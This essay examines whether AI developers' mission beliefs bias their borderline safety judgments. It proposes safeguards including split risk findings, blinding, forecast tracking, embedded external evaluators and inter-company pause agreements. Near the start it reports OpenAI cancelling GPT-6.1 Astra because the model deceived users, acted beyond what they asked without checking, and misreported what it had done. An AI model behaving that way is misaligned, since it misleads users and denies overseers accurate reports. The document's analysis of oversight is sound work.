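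The race was closer when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and six days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its own model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company made this decision because the model was too deceptive for its standards and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

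The evidence in that case was clearer than in a typical borderline case because it came from a direct comparison, which leaves less to interpret than a disputed transcript. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains that the new model did worse than the old one on two evaluations, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done. OpenAI also lost less by cancelling because it had other new models to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna that same month. Still, OpenAI gave up what it had expected to be a big improvement while a strong rival model was on the market.

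Anthropic's delayed training run is the best evidence against a strong tilt. It is the only one of the eight decisions that slowed the development of a new model, which is what the mission rationale most discourages. The delay lasted six weeks, a substantial part of a lead when the top American companies are only a few months apart. But the company's leaders chose the delay while Amodei was publicly urging the whole industry to slow down, and they may have meant it partly to persuade rivals. It shows that the leaders will sometimes slow down even when they lose ground to competitors, but not how their staff read ambiguous test results.

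### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The exchange between Calvin and Amodei in October contains the fullest public lists of evidence for each side. Each man named nine things. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Calvin's criticisms | Amodei's costly choices |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of development | An in-house chip team; $500 billion in computing deals; Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending of computing power on speeding up research | None |
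| Releases and safeguards | None | Delaying Mythos; very strong biological safeguards |
| Rules and reporting | Dropping the promise to pause; a second, weaker compliance framework | Extensive reports and system cards |
| Politics | The letter to Congress; the "second place" remark; the draft bill | Backing SB 53; an essay on AI policy; supporting export controls; a clash with the Department of War |
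| Sales and shares | None | No sales to companies based in China; giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund |

Amodei replied that the first four criticisms were about ordinary business and came before his call for the industry to slow down. He defended the new policy and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility. Calvin objects that the framework has no binding rules for models the company uses only internally.

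Apart from politics, the two lists hardly overlap, so both can be accurate. Amodei mostly lists sales, releases and political goodwill that Anthropic gave up. Calvin's first four items are about how fast Anthropic is building. None of Amodei's nine choices directly slowed Anthropic's research, although he says the Mythos delay lost the company part of its lead. The delayed training run would have been an example of a choice that did slow research, but it wasn't on his October list.

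The most suggestive pattern in the public record is that the company has given up money for safety while protecting the pace of its research. People who sincerely held the mission rationale would behave in roughly this way, but so would a company that wants to be worth more in five years, since chips, computing deals and faster research all bring in future revenue. Amodei, in Mowshowitz's summary, called them ordinary business.

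Amodei's list of nine choices has a similar problem. In November he wrote that Anthropic had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz answers that circumstances sometimes forced the company's choices in ways outsiders couldn't easily see. He doesn't suspect a scheme behind any of the nine, but a choice that a company had to make is weak evidence of its motives.

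### Are believers stricter than other people?

The mission could also have the opposite effect, because many people joined Anthropic out of fear of AI and might judge a model more harshly than a neutral expert would. Nolan reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community.

Some of the evidence supports this. In the Opus 4.6 survey, five of the 16 employees first gave an answer other than the least alarming one, even though the survey told them what was at stake. They don't seem to have been eager to clear the model. In August, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" although its own chain of claims supported "very low", explaining that it was being cautious because it was uncertain. Its biological safeguards are so strict that Mowshowitz calls them "crazy aggressive". Amodei says Anthropic adopted them after trials of how much its models could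 help with biological weapons gave worrying results, and after it had blocked possible attempts at misuse.

If fear of AI made Anthropic's staff unusually strict, OpenAI, whose attitude to safety helped drive Anthropic's founders away, should look clearly more lenient. But OpenAI took the same precaution over biology in 2025 and cancelled a finished model in 2026. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because OpenAI also has employees who fear AI, but it suggests that a company can be cautious without a special mission.

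Anthropic's growth offers another rough check. Former staff told Nolan that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it has grown. If the early believers were stricter than later hires, Anthropic's judgments should have become more lenient as the early believers' share of the staff shrank. The contrast between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 fits this, but other changes over the same months could also explain it. The tests stopped working, the models improved and the drawbacks of caution grew.

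METR's reviews are the nearest thing to an independent benchmark. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did a fairly light check based only on Anthropic's internal report. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. METR reached similar verdicts on automated research in May and November. In all three reviews, METR disagreed with Anthropic's reasoning but not with its overall conclusion about risk. This is mild evidence against both hypotheses, since a strong bias in either direction should have made Anthropic's rating differ from METR's at least once. However, the ratings are coarse, so a bias that halved an estimate could leave it in the same "low" category.

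The two hypotheses could also both be right, but about different stages of a decision. In the survey, Anthropic followed up only the alarming answers and then reported that nobody thought the model had met the threshold. In August, the private report acknowledged that a doubling was plausible, while the public one said "not yet". The assessment of the break-ins called the behaviour misaligned, while the letter to Congress attributed them to a misconfiguration. In each case, the technical judgment was more worrying than the statement to outsiders.

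Three cases are too few to establish this, and each has an innocent explanation. The five employees may have misread the question, the public report had to protect confidential data, and the letter may have been badly written. The misalignment rating is also a counterexample, since Anthropic published a more worrying grade than its argument called for. If the pattern is real, though, checking only the people who run the tests for bias would miss much of it.

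### Why the record can't isolate the belief

Anthropic openly counts the mission rationale in its decisions. In February, after rating the risks in four categories as low or very low, it concluded that its continued development passed "a societal cost-benefit test" by keeping the company in a position to do beneficial things, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. This is the legitimate way to count the mission, and little benefit was needed to outweigh risks already rated low. It is much harder to find out whether the mission also affected those ratings.

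Other motives could have led to many of the same choices. The desire for revenue is a reason to release Opus 4.6 and drop the data policy. It can also be a reason for caution, because a company whose model causes a disaster will lose customers. Anthropic also had reasons to look both fast and safe before its November share offering. The offering may have made it more candid too, since a company that hides a known risk from investors can face lawsuits. That could explain why Anthropic said in its share filing that the threshold might be imminent.

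A company that fears the government will block its models has a reason to hold back a doubtful one, whatever its staff believe. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra two months after the Hugging Face break-in and one day before it signed the White House accord. The authorities had already blocked Claude Fable 5 in an ad hoc way, according to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the same essay, Mowshowitz, who knows Anthropic well, criticises its proposal that officials should need a court's approval to block a model. He thinks the proposal looks like Anthropic putting its business interests first.

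The explanations make different predictions in some situations, and these are the ones to look for:

| Explanation | When borderline findings should be most lenient | Pattern that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission rationale | When a rival that staff consider careless is close | Findings become stricter when the closest rival is one that staff trust |
| Revenue | When the model would sell well | Leniency disappears for models the company will never sell |
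| Share offering | In the months before the sale | Findings change after November 19, 2026, on similar evidence |
| Government pressure | When officials want a release | Findings follow officials' wishes, including when they want caution |
| Fear of AI | Never | Staff rate the same evidence as more dangerous than outside experts do |

Internal models such as Model 2 are especially useful for separating the influence of this belief from that of revenue. They bring in no direct sales, so a lenient finding about one would be harder to attribute to revenue. But they speed up research, which would matter to someone who wants the company to stay at the frontier. However, outsiders know less about these models than about any others.

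Even with perfect records, it would take a long time to tell whether staff are biased. Suppose unbiased staff would clear a model in half of all borderline cases and biased staff would clear it in 65%. In eight such cases, the unbiased staff would clear six or more about 14% of the time and the biased staff about 43% of the time, so six clearances out of eight would be weak evidence of bias. Telling the two groups apart reliably would take about 85 cases. Anthropic grades four kinds of risk every three to six months, or 8 to 16 grades a year. If a quarter of those were borderline, collecting 85 would take more than 20 years.

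Outsiders can't tell which cases were borderline. They know about the five employees in the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic mentioned them in its system card, and about the private estimate of just under 2 because METR read it. If a team resolves its doubts before anyone writes them down, the published finding looks the same as one that was never in doubt.

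## What could keep the belief from biasing the judgment?

Companies can reduce the chance that thinking about a rival biases a finding, or at least make the bias easier to catch, without asking staff to give up the mission rationale. Most of the useful measures change what people know while they judge the evidence and what they must write down.

### Sign the finding before discussing the rival

A company can divide the work between two groups. The first estimates the risk without considering competitors and signs its finding. The second takes that estimate as fixed, decides whether to proceed, and must write down any argument about rivals, along with the numbers behind it. As before, severe harm counts as 100 units, and a month's delay counts as 2 before anyone considers rivals. For the safety lead's model, the two documents might look like this:

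> **Finding (signed Monday)**
>
> We assessed whether this model, with its present safeguards, could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Two of five tests came out above the alarm level. Of six experts who read the transcripts, three thought the help was serious, two did not, and one was undecided. We estimate a 3% chance that releasing the model now, instead of after another month's work on safeguards, leads to severe harm. The experts' estimates ran from 1% to 7%. We did not consider rivals.

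> **Decision (Wednesday)** Based on the finding, we put the risk at 3% and the expected harm of releasing now at 3. Leaving out rivals, we put the harm from waiting at 2. Company B plans a release next week, and we see a 30% chance that a month's delay lets B take the lead. We rate the harm from B taking the lead at 4, so this adds 1.2. The total harm from waiting is 3.2, which is more than 3, so we will release. We would reverse this decision if the chance that B takes the lead were below 25%.

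The decision may be wrong, but a board member can see that it depends entirely on Company B and that the 30% is barely high enough. Without the second document, the same release might have been justified by a risk estimate of 1.9%, with no mention of B. Keeping the two documents separate also guards against counting the rival twice, provided nobody reopens the finding after reading the decision.

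Public health agencies have for decades kept the assessment of a risk distinct from the choice of what to do about it. The US National Research Council urged this in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), but advised against moving the two tasks into separate organisations, because assessors need to know which questions the decision-makers face. The long use of this practice doesn't prove that it makes estimates more accurate.

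Anthropic already does part of this. Its February report rated the risks first and then weighed them against the company's mission, but both steps were in one report, which the same two executives approved.

The split could fail because the people writing the finding also read the news. They may also learn roughly what limit the decision group applies and unintentionally let their estimates drift below it. If the company logged every draft, a reviewer could at least see whether an estimate fell after someone mentioned a launch date.

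### Fix the test, then hide the stakes

A team that chooses its tests after seeing some results can usually find a reassuring one. Medical researchers had the same problem. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, compared large American trials of heart disease treatments from before and after 2000, when researchers began registering their main outcome in advance. They found that 17 of the 30 earlier trials showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

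A safety team could likewise record beforehand which tests count, how many rounds it will run and how it will treat a missing answer. Under such a plan, Anthropic would have followed up on either all the survey answers about Claude Opus 4.6 or none. In its review of that survey, METR also recommended a bigger sample and more neutral framing, which a company could settle in advance.

Such plans go out of date quickly because models become too capable for the tests. Anthropic dropped some of its fixed testing rules in 2024 for roughly that reason. A good plan must therefore also specify what happens when the tests stop working, including whether an unclear result counts as crossing the threshold. That default probably matters more than any single score, since Anthropic treated unclear evidence in opposite ways for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6.

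Hiding the stakes from the people who interpret results should also help. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others judged the same outcomes without knowing. On average, the assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36%, measured as an odds ratio. That is similar to the bias in most of the experiments on lawyers and advisers, and these assessors were clinicians judging real patients.

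Even experts in matching physical evidence can be swayed by context. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, showed each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. This time the examiners heard that the pair came from a notorious FBI mistake. Four of the five changed their conclusion. The sample is tiny, but those four contradicted their own earlier judgments of the same prints.

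An AI company can't hide the existence of rivals from the people who grade transcripts, but it can withhold release dates and reports about competitors' plans. It could also remove the model's name and mix in transcripts from rivals' public models so that graders don't know whose model they are judging, though some would recognise their own model's style. Senior staff will know the launch schedule in any case, so blinding protects the graders' scores better than the final estimate.

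### Arguing the other side

Telling people to be fair does very little to reduce this bias. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies on whether it deters murder. Participants rated the study that agreed with them as better, even when told to be as objective as a judge. The bias disappeared in a group told to ask, at each step, whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had found the opposite. A safety team could ask whether it would find a transcript equally reassuring if it came from a rival's model.

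The lawsuit experiments point the same way. When Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff warned students about the bias and had them list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap between the two sides' guesses fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. But when students in another attempt wrote an essay making the best case they could for their opponent, the gap if anything grew. People may learn more from looking for weaknesses in their own argument than from arguing the other side's.

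One popular idea is to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against release whatever they privately think. In *Effects of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry on decision making* (1990), Schwenk combined earlier experiments and found that people decided better after a formal critique than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. Sincere dissent seems to work better still. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that someone who sincerely disagreed stimulated better thinking in a group than any of three versions of the assigned role. If a company has an employee who already thinks the model is too dangerous, it would do better to give that person the job, provided their career won't suffer for it.

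A company could also ask a believer in the mission and a sceptic for separate estimates and average them. In the second valuation experiment by Moore and colleagues, the sellers' and buyers' advisers were each off by about $4 million, but their estimates averaged $13.7 million, close to the professors' $14 million. Averaging works this well only if the two biases are about the same size. In Spamann's experiment, the two sides averaged 35%, compared with 40% for the students acting as judges.

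The audience matters too, because people who know what their audience wants tend to move towards it. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), a review of research on accountability, Lerner and Tetlock conclude that people think most self-critically when they expect to justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience cares more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular result.

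Having to justify a judgment can reduce bias, but only if people know about it before they start. In *Accountability and the perseverance of first impressions* (1983), Tetlock found that people given evidence from a murder trial put too much weight on whatever they read first, unless they knew from the outset that they would have to justify their verdict. Telling them only after they had read the evidence made no difference.

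A company could apply this by choosing each finding's reviewer at random after the team has signed the finding. The pool of reviewers would include people who want the company to lead and people who don't. The main weakness is that AI safety is a small field in which most people know each other's views.

### Keep score on rivals

Some of the predictions in the argument about Company B can soon be checked. The decision group could record an 80% chance that B releases within two weeks and a 70% chance that its model lacks comparable safeguards, then check both a month later. A September forecast that OpenAI would release GPT-6.1 Astra regardless of its test results would have proved wrong within weeks.

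Written forecasts matter because people remember their wrong forecasts as more accurate than they were. Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many of the experts did little better than chance, and those who were wrong often insisted that they had almost been right.

A record of forecasts could also reveal a bias much faster than a record of risk determinations. Suppose staff make ten separate forecasts that a rival will behave carelessly, each at 80%, and it does so only four times. If 80% had been the right figure, the chance of four or fewer would be less than 1%. The decision group would then have good reason to lower its rating of the harm from a rival's lead. In the example, lowering it from 4 to 2 would reduce the total harm from waiting to 2.6, so the company should delay.

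The most important prediction, that the company would lose its lead if it delayed, is also the hardest to check. If the company releases its model without delay, nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. Staff could also protect their record by wording forecasts vaguely, so someone outside the group should write the questions.

### Let outsiders make the finding

Anthropic has gone furthest in giving outsiders access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company gave a team from METR employee-like access in October, and that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors. It adds that Anthropic can't veto their findings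 but can require redactions within set categories, and that Anthropic decides what falls into those categories.

InternetUA's report on the arrangement (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture among those categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues working on alignment. Evaluators with this much access could learn of doubts that don't appear in any published report.

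OpenAI's version is narrower. It signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused. This restriction matters because evidence of a biased judgment would come largely from conversations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to match Anthropic.

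*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the more conventional structure set out in the White House accord. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Donald Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

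| Arrangement | What outsiders see | What outsiders decide | Can the company end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Their published conclusions, subject to redactions | Yes |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Models, records and staff relevant to agreed questions | Their conclusions, with tighter limits on publishing what staff say | Yes, and it is only a first phase |
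| White House accord | Enough to check the company's controls | Whether the controls work | Yes, since it is voluntary |
| Illinois law, from 2028 | The company's practices, once a year | The audit's conclusions | No |

Illinois's yearly audit requirement is the most secure safeguard, because a company can't cancel it when an auditor becomes inconvenient. But companies release new models every few months, so the audit will usually come after the decisions it examines. It could therefore reveal a pattern of lenient findings more easily than correct it.

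Under both arrangements, the company still determines the risk itself. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that these schemes "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. To give them weight, a company could, in each borderline case, either adopt the outsiders' estimate or publish its reasons for departing from it. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to explain why it preferred "not yet by a factor of 2" to METR's "roughly two".

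### Are outsiders any better placed?

One objection is that outsiders know less than employees. An employee who has worked with a model for months may understand an odd transcript that puzzles a visitor. Giving outsiders access like an employee's addresses much of this objection. Outsiders who test only a finished model miss a good deal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

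Access doesn't guarantee that the public learns what the evaluators know. After assessing Anthropic's research, METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk but had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Outsiders can also have ties to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also objects to Anthropic's comparison with resident bank examiners, because examiners work for a government and the bank can't send them away.

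METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier companies, and that it discloses any conflicts it can't remove. It does accept a significant amount of free model use from the companies it assesses. The objection about staff numbers is weaker than it looks, because six people can recheck one borderline finding even though they can't watch everything Anthropic does. The objection about revocable access is much stronger, and Amodei seems to accept part of it. According to Mowshowitz, embedded evaluators are among the five elements Amodei wants in any federal AI law.

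Depending on a company's goodwill can affect an evaluator's judgment. METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and let each company withdraw without an announcement. METR writes that its need for good working relationships affected some judgment calls, such as how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

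METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. That is understandable, but it withholds the evidence people most need to test the mission rationale, which depends on one company being more careful than another. METR now has agreements to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so few organisations are better placed to make that comparison.

Most of these complaints concern money, friendship and access. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes remedies for such problems, including mandatory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. An evaluator could meet all these requirements and still believe that Anthropic must lead, or that nobody should be building such models at all.

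Excluding everyone with an opinion would leave almost no qualified reviewers. A company could instead ask reviewers to state, before they see any evidence, how bad they think it would be for each rival to lead, and publish their answers with the review. It could also choose specialists whose main concern is something other than AI. SecureBio, which also evaluates Anthropic's models, is probably closer to the impartial biosecurity expert in the accountants' third party test than any group founded out of concern about AI. If reviewers with different commitments reach the same finding, their biases are unlikely to explain it.

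### Agreements that weaken the argument itself

All these measures leave the rival in place, but an agreement between companies could make the rival less of a reason to hurry. Suppose Company B promises to delay its own release for as long as the safety lead's company does, and has an 80% chance of keeping its word. The chance that waiting lets Company B get ahead falls from 30% to 6%, and the total expected loss from waiting falls from 3.2 to 2.24. The expected harm from releasing now is 3, so the company should now wait, and the safety lead has less reason to hope for a favourable finding.

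Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways companies could work together: testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other, sharing computing power for safety work, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a safety threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot. Staff who test a rival's model can base their judgment on test results instead of suspicion.

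Competition law is an obstacle to the more ambitious agreements. Felstead identifies four dangers: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. A joint pause looks a lot like restricting output, because competitors would be agreeing to supply less. Fear of an investigation may deter companies even from lawful agreements. Until 2024, American regulators had joint guidelines recognising that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers. Anthropic asked that year for guidance on what AI companies may do together. Felstead suggests new guidance, and legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research and information sharing.

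The law has some merit, though, because the leading companies could use a safety pact to protect their position against newcomers, and people convinced that their own company should lead would be helping to write the terms. Government approval of each agreement would reduce that danger. It would also help if the pact covered safeguards and notice of releases before it covered speed, since the first two do less to lock in the companies' current ranking.

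No agreement yet covers everyone who matters. The six signatories of the White House accord promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, but none of them is Chinese. A pact also needs a trigger, such as a model crossing a capability threshold. If each company judged whether its own model had crossed it, a company could avoid a pause without openly breaking its promise by interpreting a few disputed transcripts in its own favor. An agreement to pause would therefore need outsiders to decide whether the trigger had been met.
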